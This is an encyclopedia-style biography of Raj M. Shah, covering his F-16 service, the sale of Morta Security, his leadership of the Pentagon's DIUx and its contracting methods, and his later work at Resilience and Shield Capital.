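# Raj M. Shah: F-16 pilot, head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and defense-technology investor

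## From F-16 pilot to cybersecurity founder, up to 2016

Raj M. Shah is an American fighter pilot, cybersecurity founder and venture capitalist. From 2016 to 2018 he ran the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx), an office the Pentagon opened in 2015 to buy technology from commercial companies. He later co-founded Resilience, which sells insurance against cyberattacks, and Shield Capital, which invests in young companies whose technology has both commercial and national security uses. He has also continued to serve part-time in the Air National Guard, a reserve force of the US Air Force. With Christopher Kirchhoff, who helped set up DIUx, he wrote *Unit X* (2024), a book about the office. Raj Shah, a White House deputy press secretary under Donald Trump, and Rajiv Shah, who headed the US aid agency under Barack Obama, are different people.

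Many organisations have published biographies of Shah, but few give years. The Defense Innovation Unit (2024) gives dates for his time at DIUx and his latest reserve post. Most of the other years in the table come from The Network Search's *Raj Shah*, a profile that software seems to have assembled, so they may be unreliable. The Stimson Center's *Raj Shah* lists the last three posts as current.

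| Years | Post |
| --- | --- |
| From 2000 | F-16 pilot, Air National Guard |
| 2006–2007 | Special assistant, Office of the Secretary of Defense |
| 2012–2014 | Co-founder and chief executive, Morta Security |
| 2014–2016 | Senior director of strategy, Palo Alto Networks |
| 2016–2018 | Managing partner, DIUx |
| From 2018 | Co-founder and chairman, Resilience |
| From 2020 | Co-founder and managing partner, Shield Capital |
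| From October 2024 | Director, Joint Reserve Detachment, Defense Innovation Unit |

### A fighter without a map

Shah traces his interest in how the military buys technology to his first combat deployment, in Iraq in 2006. He gave his fullest account of it on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Silicon Valley and the Future of Warfare*. His squadron supported ground troops by circling above them at about 500 miles an hour, or a mile roughly every seven seconds, and much of this work was near the border with Iran. A pilot who strayed too far could cause an international incident or, as Shah put it, have the general find out and send him home from the war.

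The F-16 had GPS, which gave the aircraft's coordinates, but a moving map also needs a stored map with borders drawn on it and software that shifts the map on a cockpit screen as the aircraft flies. Shah explained in a 2016 speech, covered in Air Force Reserve Command's *Carter Announces Version 2.0 of Defense Innovation Unit Experimental* (2016), that the F-16's software did not allow for such a map. The pilot, often flying at night, therefore could not see at a glance which country was underneath him.

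Private pilots had already solved this problem. Shah said that in the same year he could have rented a Cessna and had a moving map by bringing a Compaq handheld with hundred-dollar software. Several pilots in the squadron already owned iPAQs, Compaq's pocket computers, which they used in their trailers on base. They downloaded the map software, took the handhelds flying and found that they worked. Shah told the Council on Foreign Relations that one advantage of a single-seat aircraft like the F-16 is that you can bring what you want. He added that troops throughout the military were patching their equipment with cheap commercial products in the same way.

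The details vary slightly between tellings. A *Wall Street Journal* review of *Unit X*, reposted by the Hudson Institute, opens with Shah loading the maps onto a $300 iPAQ on his own initiative, with no mention of squadron mates. In the 2016 speech, Shah said the Cessna pilots had iPads, which Apple did not sell until 2010; he was probably updating the example for his audience. These differences don't change the main story, though every version originates with Shah.

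The episode led Shah to ask why the software in one of the world's most advanced fighters had fallen behind what any hobby pilot could buy. He blamed purchasing. In 2016 he said that getting the same map into the aircraft through official channels would have cost "many millions of dollars" and taken several years. On the podcast he repeated former deputy secretary of defense Robert Work's view that the Pentagon has no trouble innovating but struggles to adopt innovations.

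The price comparison makes the handheld look somewhat better than it should. An iPAQ in the cockpit doesn't connect to the aircraft's own systems, so nobody has to prove that it won't interfere with them, and equipping one pilot is a much smaller job than upgrading a whole fleet. But the pilots just needed to know where Iran was, and the official process had no quick way to give them that.

### Princeton, McKinsey and the Pentagon staff

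Shah later flew two more combat deployments, for a total of three in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to the Defense Innovation Unit. A photograph in *177th Airmen Deploy* (Hecht, 2010) shows him, then a captain in the New Jersey Air National Guard, boarding an aircraft on 22 March 2010 to deploy to Southwest Asia. By 2024 he was a lieutenant colonel in the California Air National Guard.

Shah pursued a civilian career alongside his military service. He earned a bachelor's degree from Princeton and an MBA from the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania. According to the Federalist Society, his Princeton degree was from what was then the Woodrow Wilson School of public policy. He began his business career as a consultant at McKinsey. His biographers don't give years for either degree or the McKinsey job.

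He also worked as a special assistant in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the civilian staff that supports the head of the Pentagon. A C4ISRNET conference biography, *Managing Partner, Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, Department of Defense*, places this job before his first company. The only dates for it, 2006 to 2007, come from The Network Search, which gives the correct job title but lists a Pennsylvania construction firm as the employer. If those years are correct, Shah was working at the Pentagon within about a year of improvising around its equipment.

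### Morta Security

Shah founded Morta Security in 2012 with Vishaal Hariprasad, an Air Force Reserve captain and combat veteran who later followed him to DIUx. Almost all coverage of the company led with the founders' backgrounds. Ellen Messmer of the trade publication Network World quoted Morta's description of its leaders as "executives and engineers from the National Security Agency", the US agency for electronic spying and code-breaking. Shah told her he had supported the agency as an Air Force reservist. The Register's *Palo Alto Networks snaps up NSA-trained security company* (2014) added the Army and the Air Force to the leaders' former employers.

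Morta worked in stealth, meaning that it built its product without describing it publicly. Primack (2013) listed its first funding round in *Venture capital deals* on 13 February 2013. The backers included three large Silicon Valley firms, Andreessen Horowitz, Greylock Partners and Norwest Venture Partners, along with Data Collective and two individuals, Larry Link and Peter Wagner. The company did not disclose the amount. It made no further news until it was sold, when Messmer noted that it had still not introduced a product.

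Early descriptions of what Morta was building are vague. A customer on Palo Alto Networks' user forum quoted Morta's website as promising "a new paradigm to counter advanced cyber threats" (*PA acquires stealth mode startup Morta*). Shah told the trade magazine CRN that daily work against advanced adversaries had led the team to a "novel way to discover advanced malware in networks" (*Palo Alto Acquires Startup Morta Security, Adds Former NSA Talent*). The Register mentioned attack prediction and pattern analysis. *Palo Alto Networks Buys Security Startup Morta* (Burt, 2014) noted that the buyer had not explained what the technology specifically did.

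The clearest description of Morta's technology came two months after the sale was announced. In *What Our Cyvera and Morta Acquisitions Mean For Palo Alto Networks*, Howard (2014) called it "the ability to detect lateral movement in a compromised network". In lateral movement, an intruder who has taken over one machine, often an unimportant one, moves to others on the same network until he reaches something worth stealing. A firewall at the edge of the network detects little of this, because the traffic never crosses the edge. Rick Howard, the buyer's chief security officer, was writing to promote the purchase, but he presumably knew what the technology did.

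### What Palo Alto Networks paid for

Palo Alto Networks, a firewall maker in Santa Clara, completed its purchase of Morta on 26 December 2013 and announced it on 6 January 2014. The announcement (Palo Alto Networks, 2014) did not include the price. Palo Alto Networks' *Form 10-Q* (2014), its next quarterly report to the US securities regulator, gives the price as $10.345 million in cash. The company held back $2.5 million of this in case it was later owed compensation for problems on Morta's side.

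The report also breaks the price into parts. Under the usual accounting method, a buyer first puts a fair value on everything in the purchased company that it can identify separately, such as software or patents, and subtracts the debts it takes over. Whatever part of the price remains unexplained goes on the books as goodwill. For Morta the sum was:

| Part of the price | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Goodwill | $10.094 million |
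| Identified intangible assets | $2.200 million |
| Net liabilities taken on | −$1.949 million |
| Total | $10.345 million |

Morta's liabilities nearly cancelled out the value of its technology and other assets, leaving only $251,000 of identifiable value, about 2% of the price. The other 98% was goodwill, which Palo Alto Networks attributed primarily to "human capital with threat intelligence experience and capabilities", meaning Morta's team. Its founder, Nir Zuk, had also told CRN that the deal "helps give us the people".

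The intangible assets support the same conclusion. Of the $2.2 million, $1.9 million was unfinished research that the company labelled "held for defensive purposes". Under US accounting rules, a defensive asset is one that the buyer does not plan to use actively and keeps mainly so that competitors cannot have it. Consistent with this, Palo Alto Networks began writing the research down immediately, over three years, whereas companies normally carry a purchased research project at full value until they finish or abandon it.

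This seems to conflict with what the company was telling customers. Its marketing chief, René Bonvanie, told Messmer that Morta's technology "will show up in our product soon", and Howard was still presenting it as part of the platform in March. Both accounts could be true if the engineers rebuilt their ideas inside the buyer's own products without using the original code. That seems the most likely explanation, and it would explain why the people were worth so much more than the research. The valuation was preliminary and unaudited, but a company has more reason to be careful in a regulatory filing than in a blog post.

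The deal was small for the industry. A week before the announcement, FireEye, a competitor, had bought the security firm Mandiant for about $1 billion. Palo Alto Networks had $141 million in revenue in the quarter it bought Morta, and in the same quarter it paid $20 million, nearly twice Morta's price, to extend a mutual agreement not to sue. It is impossible to tell whether Morta's investors made money without knowing how much they put in. The price excludes any shares that Palo Alto Networks may have granted to keep Morta's staff.

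Shah stayed on as senior director of strategy, reviewing acquisitions and technology partnerships, until Defense Secretary Ash Carter chose him to run DIUx in May 2016.

### Why start-ups avoided the Pentagon

Morta's founders came from the military and intelligence services and knew the government's security problems first-hand. Shah said their investors still advised them against government work. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that venture firms often gave young companies that advice and said, "my very first startup, I received the same advice."

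The reasons start with how the Pentagon buys weapons. Nobody can comparison-shop for an aircraft carrier, as Kirchhoff pointed out in the same interview. Only one, two or three companies can build one. These are prime contractors, or "primes", the few large firms, such as Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon, that hold the main weapons contracts. With so little competition, there is no market price to check a bill against, so the government audits the supplier's costs. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for most US government contracts, sets out the procedures at great length. Following them is a routine business expense for a prime, but a start-up would have to build an accounting system that fits the Pentagon's audits before it could compete seriously for a contract.

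Slow contracting is also a problem for start-ups, which spend more than they earn in their early years and live on investors' money. Shah reckoned that a start-up has to prove its worth about every 18 months to raise more. Kirchhoff said most contracts under the Federal Acquisition Regulation took 18 to 24 months, while Shah said the average Pentagon acquisition process took three to four years. The two men may have been measuring different stretches of the process, and both were giving round numbers in conversation about a problem they had been hired to fix. On Kirchhoff's figure, a company that starts bidding the day after it raises money will have to return to its investors before the contract arrives, or just as it does. On Shah's, it will have to raise money at least twice without a contract from its largest prospective customer.

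Kirchhoff also argued that a venture capitalist would choose a company pursuing a $25 trillion consumer technology market over one pursuing the Pentagon's $280 billion weapons budget. The $25 trillion cannot be right as a figure for yearly sales, since it is close to the output of the entire US economy. But the argument would hold with a far smaller figure, especially since companies selling to the Pentagon also have to deal with the paperwork.

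One way around the problem is dual-use technology, which a company sells to both civilian and military customers. Civilian sales can keep the company in business while the Pentagon decides whether to buy. For example, private pilots had already paid for the development of the map software on the iPAQs, and the Air Force could have bought it at the same price. Morta's work would also have suited both markets, since intruders move through a bank's network much as they do through a ministry's.

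Some people in the industry also had political reasons for keeping their distance. In June 2013, while Morta was still in stealth, Edward Snowden began to reveal the extent of the National Security Agency's surveillance. When the sale became public, network architect Steve Puluka wrote on the *PA acquires stealth mode startup Morta* thread that the agency connection made him nervous and that security equipment did not need more back doors. Shah acknowledged the distrust of those years but thought it secondary, saying "the issue wasn't philosophical, it was business."

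Shah's own company, Morta, lasted at most two years, from its founding in 2012 to its sale in December 2013. If the founders had ignored their investors and applied for an ordinary Pentagon contract on the first day, the award would have come around the time they sold the company by Kirchhoff's estimate, or a year or more after the sale by Shah's.

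## Running the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office, 2016 to 2018

DIUx had been open for only eight months when Carter put Shah in charge, and it had achieved little. Under its first director, George Duchak, who came from military research agencies, the office mainly introduced companies to military buyers, who still had to put them through the ordinary contracting process. Breaking Defense's *SecDef Carter Unveils DIUX 2.0; Cans Current Leadership* reported that technology officials from the armed services gave the office faint praise on a panel that May. The Army's official thought it could usefully organise technology "petting zoos". Congress was more seriously critical. In a passage of the 2017 defense bill quoted in Government Executive's *Pentagon Shakes Up Silicon Valley Outreach*, it faulted the Pentagon for courting new suppliers without doing enough about the long contracting processes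 that kept them away.

Carter relaunched the office on 11 May 2016 and sent Duchak back to the Pentagon. Four partners took over, with Shah as managing partner. The others were Isaac Taylor, who had run operations at Google's research laboratory, Google X; Vishaal Hariprasad, Shah's co-founder at Morta; and Kirchhoff, from the White House's National Security Council staff. In his announcement, published by the Belfer Center as *What’s Next for DoD’s First Start-Up*, Carter also said that the office would report directly to him and that he was requesting $30 million in new money for it. That was tiny compared with the nearly $72 billion he wanted for research and development that year, but he expected the military services to add to it. By July the office could sign contracts itself.

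Gerstell writes in *"Hacking" the Pentagon to Unclog its Technological Arteries*, a review of *Unit X*, that Carter also let Shah and Kirchhoff waive procurement regulations. Carter's announcement doesn't mention this power. A defense secretary can't set aside most laws, so it was probably a power to seek waivers from the Pentagon's own rules.

### Section 815

The office's contracting method started with Lauren Dailey, who already ran acquisition there when Shah and Kirchhoff arrived. Shah told the Council on Foreign Relations that they met her in their first week (the podcast transcript spells her name "Daly"). She had been reading the latest defense authorization act, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy, and thought section 815 might let the office move much faster. When Shah asked for a report, she had already written a 20-page one. The next week she and Kirchhoff flew to Washington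 to persuade the Pentagon's lawyers, and Carter eventually approved the plan.

Section 815 widened the Pentagon's power to sign other transaction agreements, which fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation. The Pentagon could use them to pay for prototypes. If a company had won its prototype award competitively and the prototype succeeded, the Pentagon could give that company a production contract without another competition.

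So DIUx needed a competition that was quick enough for a start-up and still counted as a competition. Its answer was the commercial solutions opening. Dailey didn't build it alone. Carter credited contracting specialists at the Army's Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey, and especially Paul Milenkowic, in a July 2016 speech, the Department of Defense's *Remarks On Opening DIUx East and Announcing the Defense Innovation Board*. That speech and GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal spending for Congress, describe the process in similar terms:

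1. A military organisation brings a problem. The staff work out what it needs and check that companies already sell something that might help.
2. The office posts the problem on its website for about ten days. Any company can reply, usually with no more than five pages or 15 slides.
3. The staff and the military customer read the replies and invite the most promising companies to pitch.
4. The companies that pitch best submit full proposals and negotiate prototype agreements. They can bargain over the terms, including who owns the intellectual property.
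5. Each company builds or adapts its prototype, normally over 12 to 24 months.
6. If the prototype works, the customer can move to production with no new competition.

An ordinary military purchase starts with a list of requirements, so the buyer has to know in advance roughly what the solution looks like. The office's process lets the buyer learn this from companies' proposals. For one later project, a communications network linking government and commercial satellites, the office received 132 proposals and signed nine agreements. Officials told GAO they had no fixed requirements at the start and learned what was possible from the companies' offers.

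The office also tried to get its military customers to pay, which Carter called co-investment. It aimed to have someone inside the military who wanted the product enough to keep buying it after the prototype stage. In Shah's first months, customers put in three dollars for every dollar from DIUx. GAO found that customers supplied more than 90% of the money for prototypes from 2016 to 2023.

### How fast it was

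The office's first agreement, with Halo Neuroscience, took 31 days. The company's headset looks like headphones and applies a weak electric current to the head. The company said this helped the brain adapt to training, and special operations troops were to try it for marksmanship and strength. By late July 2016 the office had started work on 15 projects. A Department of Defense fact sheet, *DIUx 2.0*, lists small drones that could map caves and tunnels without GPS, software to search millions of social media posts for extremist images, and wind-powered drones that could stay at sea for months.

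In October Shah told reporters that DIUx had signed 12 agreements worth $36 million in the previous quarter (Department of Defense, 2016). The average time from a company's first reply to a signed agreement was 59 days. His figures for the whole period are much less precise. On the podcast he recalled "dozens of contracts a quarter" and "a couple hundred million in the first two years", which would have ended in early 2018.

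The office didn't keep up that speed. It aimed to make awards within 60 to 90 days of a company's proposal, but GAO found that 85% of the awards made from 2016 to 2023 took longer than 90 days. The average was about 172 days. That is less than a third of Kirchhoff's lower figure for ordinary contracts. But it is nearly six months, and in 2016 DIUx's director of contracting pathways had said that a typical contract could take six months or a year.

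Staff looked into the delays in 2023. They kept the target but decided that it was an ideal they couldn't reach soon.

### The refuelling planner

In October 2016 Shah visited the Combined Air Operations Center in Qatar with members of the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of technology executives and academics advising Carter. The centre controlled military flights over 21 countries and was running the air campaign against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. It also sent tanker aircraft to refuel fighters and transports in mid-air.

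Gerstell describes how three groups of airmen did this. One worked on laptops running old versions of Windows. A second read figures aloud to the first, because the two groups' computers couldn't exchange data. A third moved magnetic pucks around a giant whiteboard to show the result. More than 1,500 flights a day depended on the centre, and plans changed constantly with the weather and the fighting. When the board fell behind, the centre often launched a tanker for a single refuelling as a precaution, which is an expensive way to deliver fuel.

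Northrop Grumman, one of the prime contractors, was supposed to fix this, but it was eight years into a ten-year overhaul that was late and over budget. DIUx put together a team of programmers who asked the airmen what they needed, then built an application for planning the refuelling. The airmen were using it within six months.

The planner reportedly cost $1.5 million, compared with $745 million for Northrop's unfinished system. The planner handled only refuelling, while Northrop had taken on a much broader modernisation of the centre's software. To match that scope, DIUx would have had to write many more applications, get them to share data securely and maintain them for years. A fair comparison would set the $1.5 million against the share of Northrop's bill that went on refuelling software.

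The timing is harder to defend than the price. Eight years into the overhaul, airmen were still pushing pucks around a board. The refuelling part could have come first, since the commercial technology for it already existed, as it had for the maps on Shah's iPAQ.

### Sixty overnight flights

Shah took 60 overnight flights to Washington while he had the job, about one every eleven days, though he had expected to spend his time winning over Silicon Valley. Kirchhoff recalled that when Carter met the pair in a Pentagon corridor for the third time in three weeks, he said he was paying them to work out west, and they replied that they had to come back to "beat up your own bureaucrats".

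According to Shah, some congressional staff held up DIUx because they were angry with Carter over something unrelated, such as military transport aircraft. Others thought people in Silicon Valley were hippies with no interest in defense. The most determined opponents were officials and contractors who had spent a decade and perhaps billions of dollars on a program that a start-up now proposed to replace.

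Gerstell's example is a plan for small satellites to detect North Korean missiles. They would have carried synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes from many points along a satellite's path into one detailed image. Unlike an ordinary camera, it works at night and through cloud. When the DIUx team found a solution like this, they would run into a general whose long-running project the solution threatened, or congressional budget staff protecting a favourite program.

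This account comes from the people who were trying to get the money, and Congress had better reasons for caution than Shah's list suggests. Carter was asking Congress to fund an office that would skip many of the usual purchasing rules, and in 2016 he had few results to show. He issued a formal charter for DIUx that July, after "persistent doubts from Congress" (Nextgov, *DOD memo clarifies DIUX mission*, 2016).

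### From prototype to purchase

A quick prototype award is of limited use if the military never buys the product in quantity. GAO's figures, which rely on DIU's own data and run five years past Shah's departure, show how often that happened:

| DIU awards, fiscal years 2016–2023 | |
| --- | --- |
| Prototype agreements | 450 |
| Money committed to prototypes | $1.7 billion |
| Prototype agreements that led to production | 62 |
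| Most the military could spend on that production | More than $5.5 billion |

DIU reported that 51% of projects with at least one finished prototype went on to production, which it counted as its success rate. The 62 agreements are 14% of the 450, a figure that understates the office's record because many prototypes were unfinished and several companies often worked on the same problem. The $5.5 billion is a ceiling, and the military may have spent far less.

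Officials told GAO that a prototype could work and still not be adopted because the program office, the part of a military service that would have to buy and maintain it, couldn't find long-term funding. Two companies finished prototypes of a small undersea drone for the Navy in 2019, and one of them got a production contract in 2023, a very long wait for a start-up. Shah's team had fixed the delay between meeting a company and paying it, but the delay between prototype and production depended mostly on budgets that others controlled. DIU's leaders admitted in 2023 that the office's work had so far had a limited effect, partly for this reason.

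Shah prefers to judge the office by how widely its buying method spread. DIUx published a 99-page guide for other Pentagon buyers, according to Federal News Network. In 2024 Shah said on a Council on Foreign Relations podcast that "some $70 billion" of purchases had since gone through the new approach, across several organisations. Kirchhoff said on the same podcast that the method was "responsible for" that sum.

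They gave no breakdown of the $70 billion, but DIU's own purchases can account for only a small part of it. Its $1.7 billion in prototypes is about 2%, and adding the full production ceiling brings the share to only about 10%. Nearly all the rest must come from other parts of the Pentagon. Other transaction agreements existed before Dailey read section 815, so some of those buyers would presumably have used them anyway. It seems fair to credit DIUx with showing the rest of the Pentagon a quick way to run these competitions, but too generous to credit it with the whole $70 billion.

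### Less paperwork, less scrutiny

Companies like these agreements because they avoid the Pentagon's accounting demands, which is also much of the reason critics dislike them. GAO notes that the exemption from procurement regulations generally covers the related oversight too. In some cases, the law, published by govinfo, limits which company records GAO may examine. The head of the contracting office can also waive GAO's right of access after finding that applying it would not be in the public interest.

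Competition is supposed to replace some of this scrutiny by giving the buyer prices to compare. But companies compete at the prototype stage, where the average agreement was worth about $3.8 million. The production awards that followed had an average ceiling of about $89 million, and the military could make them without asking for rival bids. Competition therefore checks prices most when the sums are small. This is a real weakness for products made mainly for soldiers, but it matters less for products with many civilian customers, because the military can see what those customers pay.

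GAO's main criticism in 2025 was that DIU couldn't tell how well it was performing. Only two of the five performance goals DIU had used since Shah's time had measurable targets: the time to award an agreement and the time to finish a prototype. DIU counted the products that reached troops but didn't consistently set a target for that number. Officials considered a success rate of roughly 50% reasonable given the risks, which may well be right, but they had no consistent target to compare it with.

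William Russell, a GAO director, discussed the audit with DefenseScoop (2025) and credited the office with showing that it could prototype and deliver commercial technology quickly. Delivering it at scale was harder, and DIU had set no measurable goals for doing so. In May 2025, DIU told GAO that it was setting up a working group on the subject.

### After Shah

Shah left in February 2018. That August the Pentagon dropped "Experimental" from the office's name, and the Department of Defense's *Redesignation of the Defense Innovation Unit* (2018) explained that DIU was "no longer an experiment". The same year the office stopped reporting directly to the secretary of defense and began reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering. Mike Brown, the next permanent director, stayed until 2022. Doug Beck, the Apple executive who had led DIUx's reservists in 2016, took over in 2023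 and again reported directly to the secretary.

Under Beck, DIU's funding also rose from $185 million in fiscal year 2023 to $983 million in 2024, more than 30 times what Carter had requested for Shah. Beck wanted fewer, larger projects aimed at the military's most urgent needs. The Association of Defense Communities' *CTO to Lead Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) reported that he resigned in August 2025 and that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, filled in.

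Owen West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs energy trader, became director in January 2026. At the same time, the Pentagon made DIU a Field Activity, a status for organisations that serve several branches of the military. West said this gave DIU permanence. Carter and Shah, by contrast, had both said that if DIUx really succeeded, the rest of the Pentagon would adopt its methods and the office could close. The Pentagon has partly adopted those methods. West (2026), in *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture*, told Congress that the commercial solutions opening and other transaction agreements were now the Pentagon's default way to buy software.

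DefenseScoop's *DIU aims to reduce the military's 'cost per kill'* (2026) reported that West was cutting DIU's seven technology areas to three: drones and autonomous warfare; "kill webs", which link satellites, sensors and command systems; and technologies that could bring very large gains in price, speed or capability. The office also helps run a drone-buying program worth about $1 billion. West promised to publish scorecards on contracting speed, equipment delivered and cost savings, which would partly answer GAO.

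Owen West did not stay long in the post. Vincent (2026), in *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes ‘leave of absence’*, reported on 2 October that West was leaving temporarily to run the Pentagon's unmanned systems portfolio and help set up a new command for autonomous warfare. His deputy, Travis Metz, who spent 25 years in venture capital and private equity, became acting director. Metz reports directly to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, as Shah did to Carter.

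## Cyber insurance, venture capital and public posts since 2018

After leaving DIUx in February 2018, Shah went back to cybersecurity with Vishaal Hariprasad, his partner at Morta and DIUx. Their new company, Arceo.ai, launched publicly in February 2019 and now sells cyber insurance under the name Resilience. Shah also co-founded the investment firm Shield Capital and has held part-time posts with a congressional commission, the NATO Innovation Fund and DIU.

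### When Resilience began

The Network Search profile dates Shah's role at Resilience from 2018, which may be right, but the company is older. Lightspeed's web page *Resilience* gives 2016 as the founding year and 2017 as the year Lightspeed invested. The trade publication Intelligent Insurer also gives 2016 as the founding year. Shah ran DIUx from May 2016 to February 2018, so the company took venture money while he was in office. Lightspeed doesn't say when he or Hariprasad joined, and start-ups sometimes give the title of co-founder to people who arrive later.

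When Arceo launched publicly, Shah was chief executive and Hariprasad was president and chief technology officer, according to the press release *Arceo.ai Launches to Bridge the Cybersecurity Insurance Gap*. Hariprasad gradually took over as chief executive. He spoke in that role when Arceo raised $37 million, although the University of Colorado listed Shah as co-chief executive for a 2020 event. The Insurer's *Cyber program manager Resilience Insurance launches with Intact capacity* reported that by the time Arceo became Resilience, Hariprasad was sole chief executive and Shah was chairman. They still hold those jobs.

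### Putting a price on a break-in

An insurer starts with the expected loss, which is the chance of an incident in a given year multiplied by its cost. It then adds its expenses, a profit and some protection against a very bad year.

Cyber losses are hard to price because the rare ones are so large. Pain and Romanosky (2026), in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, put the median annual loss from a breach at nearly $3 million, up from $190,000 fifteen years earlier. The worst tenth of incidents in 2024 cost more than $28 million on average. For a hypothetical client with a 2% chance each year of a $3 million loss and a 0.2% chance of a $28 million loss, the smaller loss adds $60,000 to the expected annual cost and the larger one adds $56,000, even though it is a tenth as likely.

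Past claims are also a poor guide to the future, since attackers change their methods. A fire usually burns one building, but a flaw in one popular program can hit hundreds of clients in the same week, so a cyber insurer has to track how many of its clients depend on the same software.

Insurers have traditionally asked applicants to describe their own security in a questionnaire. Resilience's operations center also continuously scans the internet-facing parts of a client's network, according to Hinton (2026) in *Marsh And Resilience Bundle Threat Hunting Into Asia Cyber Insurance*. It looks for software flaws, insecure remote logins and signs of trouble on the dark web, and analysts check each alert before passing it on.

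If the scan finds that the invented client has left a remote login open to the whole internet, and the insurer estimates that this doubles both chances, the expected cost rises from $116,000 to $232,000. The insurer could charge more, refuse to cover losses that come through that login, or ask the client to close it, which is usually the cheapest option for both sides.

Resilience's software also expresses a client's risk in money and ranks security measures by their return, according to FF News. For the same client, a measure that halved the original risk would save $58,000 a year on average, so it would be worth buying at $40,000 a year but not at $100,000. The accuracy of this calculation depends on the estimate of how much the measure reduces the risk.

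Resilience says it dismisses about 95% of known vulnerabilities each year as low risk and alerts clients only to the few it thinks attackers could use. Clients have fixed 77% of those. The service in Hinton's article is easy to start using because it needs no access to a client's internal systems, but a scan from outside can't show whether backups work or detect the lateral movement that Morta's technology was meant to find.

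### Who pays the claims

Resilience is a managing general agent, a firm that prices and sells policies on an insurer's behalf, so it doesn't normally pay claims itself. In the United States, the insurers are two subsidiaries of Intact, a Canadian group, according to a 2024 Resilience brochure. One Resilience company sells the policies and another provides security services. Clients can buy the insurance without the services, according to the brochure.

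Managing general agents usually earn a commission on premiums, and often a bonus if claims stay low. YesPress' *Resilience*, an unsigned profile and so weak evidence, puts the premiums on the company's policies at about $180 million in 2024. At an illustrative rate of 20%, Resilience would have earned $36 million in commission, so the premium figure makes the business look several times larger than it is.

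The arrangement also weakens the usual argument for combining insurance with security. The Geneva Association, an insurance research body that published Pain and Romanosky's report, points out that a security vendor's warranty covers only the failure of its own product, whereas an insurer gains from reducing all of a client's losses. Intact gains in this way, but how much Resilience does depends on how much of its pay is tied to claims. Resilience says on its *About us* page that it shares risk directly with clients, and Intact would presumably stop backing it if losses grew too large.

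Intact is also a large investor in Resilience, and its venture arm led a $100 million round in August 2023, according to Insurance Journal (2023). This gives Intact a second reason to want Resilience's policies to do well, but it also makes Resilience depend heavily on one group. Shah's own investment firm, Shield Capital, took part in an earlier $80 million round in November 2021, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Cyber insurance firm Resilience nabs $80m to ‘rise to the top’* (2021). Together with the $37 million for Arceo, these rounds total $217 million. YesPress gives a total of more than $224 million, and the 2017 investment may explain the difference.

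Resilience was still expanding in 2026. In June it launched a program for private equity firms, which have to manage cyber risk across many companies with different systems. Insurance Journal (2026) lists Resilience teams in cities including New York, Los Angeles, Toronto and London. In September the insurance broker Marsh began offering Resilience's scanning at no extra cost to clients who buy cyber cover through it across Asia, except in China.

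Resilience's approach is no longer unusual, though. In *A Carrier Built The Thing Vendors Have Been Selling* (2026), Hinton counted at least six proposals since March to build continuous monitoring into cyber insurance, including the one from Marsh and Resilience. On 17 September the insurer Mosaic launched a system, built in-house, that keeps monitoring clients after they buy a policy. The system is for small and midsize businesses, while Resilience concentrates on larger ones. But if more insurers build their own monitoring, they will have less need for an agent like Resilience.

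### Shield Capital

Shah founded Shield Capital with Philip Bilden, who had spent 25 years at the private equity firm HarbourVest. Shield Capital gives its founding year as 2021, while The Network Search gives 2020. The firm looks for dual-use technology in AI, autonomy, cybersecurity and space.

A venture fund raises money from outside investors and buys stakes in many young companies, expecting a few successes to pay for the rest. Shield Capital (2022) announced that its first fund had passed its $120 million target, and the fund closed in October 2023 at $186 million. By then the firm had backed more than 30 companies, including the satellite makers Albedo and Apex (Shield Capital, 2023), or about $6 million per company before fees. Shah said in the National Security Innovation Network's *Investor Spotlight* (2023) that the usual check was $2 million to $8 million.

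In that interview Shah called the Pentagon "both a generous and fickle customer". It pays on time and can help a young company test its product, but it is slow to buy. He therefore advises cybersecurity founders to start with private customers, who are plentiful, and makers of autonomous vehicles to start with the Pentagon, which has an urgent need and special powers to test them quickly. The mistake he sees founders make most often is not knowing which official will use the product, which one will buy it and whose budget will pay for it.

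Shield also has a partnership with L3Harris, a large defense contractor, in which Shield makes the investments and L3Harris helps Shield's companies. Many corporations run their own venture funds, but Shah said these tend to decide slowly, lose support when the chief executive changes and miss the best early deals. He said some of Shield's companies had already won significant contracts by teaming up with L3Harris, but he didn't name the companies. This approach is more conciliatory than that of DIUx, which took start-ups straight to the military, and it may well get a small company into a large weapons program sooner than competing with the contractor would.

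Not all of Shield's investments are obviously dual-use. In March 2026 it co-led the first funding round of UFORCE, whose autonomous systems have carried out tens of thousands of missions in Ukraine. In *Investing in UFORCE*, Shah and Kaplan base their case for the investment on Europe's need to rearm and don't mention any civilian customers.

It is unclear whether Shield has raised a second fund. PipeSeed's *Shield Capital* lists a second fund of $180 million, but this database also gives the first fund's size as $120 million, which was only its target. Shield Capital's *Announcements* from May 2024 to May 2026 include no second fund.

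### HawkEye 360, from investment to stock market

Shield's most visible success is HawkEye 360, which already appeared among its notable investments in January 2023. The company's satellites fly in groups of three and pick up radio signals from ships, radars and other transmitters. A signal reaches each satellite at a slightly different time, which helps locate its source.

HawkEye sells this information mainly to governments. Its customers include the Space Force and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery and maps for the US government, according to Washington Technology's *HawkEye 360 files to go public* (2026). US government work made up 61% of its sales in 2025, and it had $302.6 million in unfilled orders at the end of the year. Washington Technology's *HawkEye 360's public offering hauls in $416M* (2026) gives 2025 revenue as $117.6 million, while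 Via Satellite's *HawkEye 360 Raises $416M, Pricing at High End for IPO* (2026) gives $98.7 million. The higher figure may include a business HawkEye bought in December 2025.

In May 2026 the company sold 16 million shares to the public at $26 each, which valued it at $2.4 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Surveillance Firm Hawkeye 360 Raises $416 Million in IPO* (2026). The shares closed at $34 on the first day. Shield's gain is harder to judge because it wasn't among the three large holders that Washington Technology named, the smallest of which had 5%, and early investors usually can't sell until about six months after a listing.

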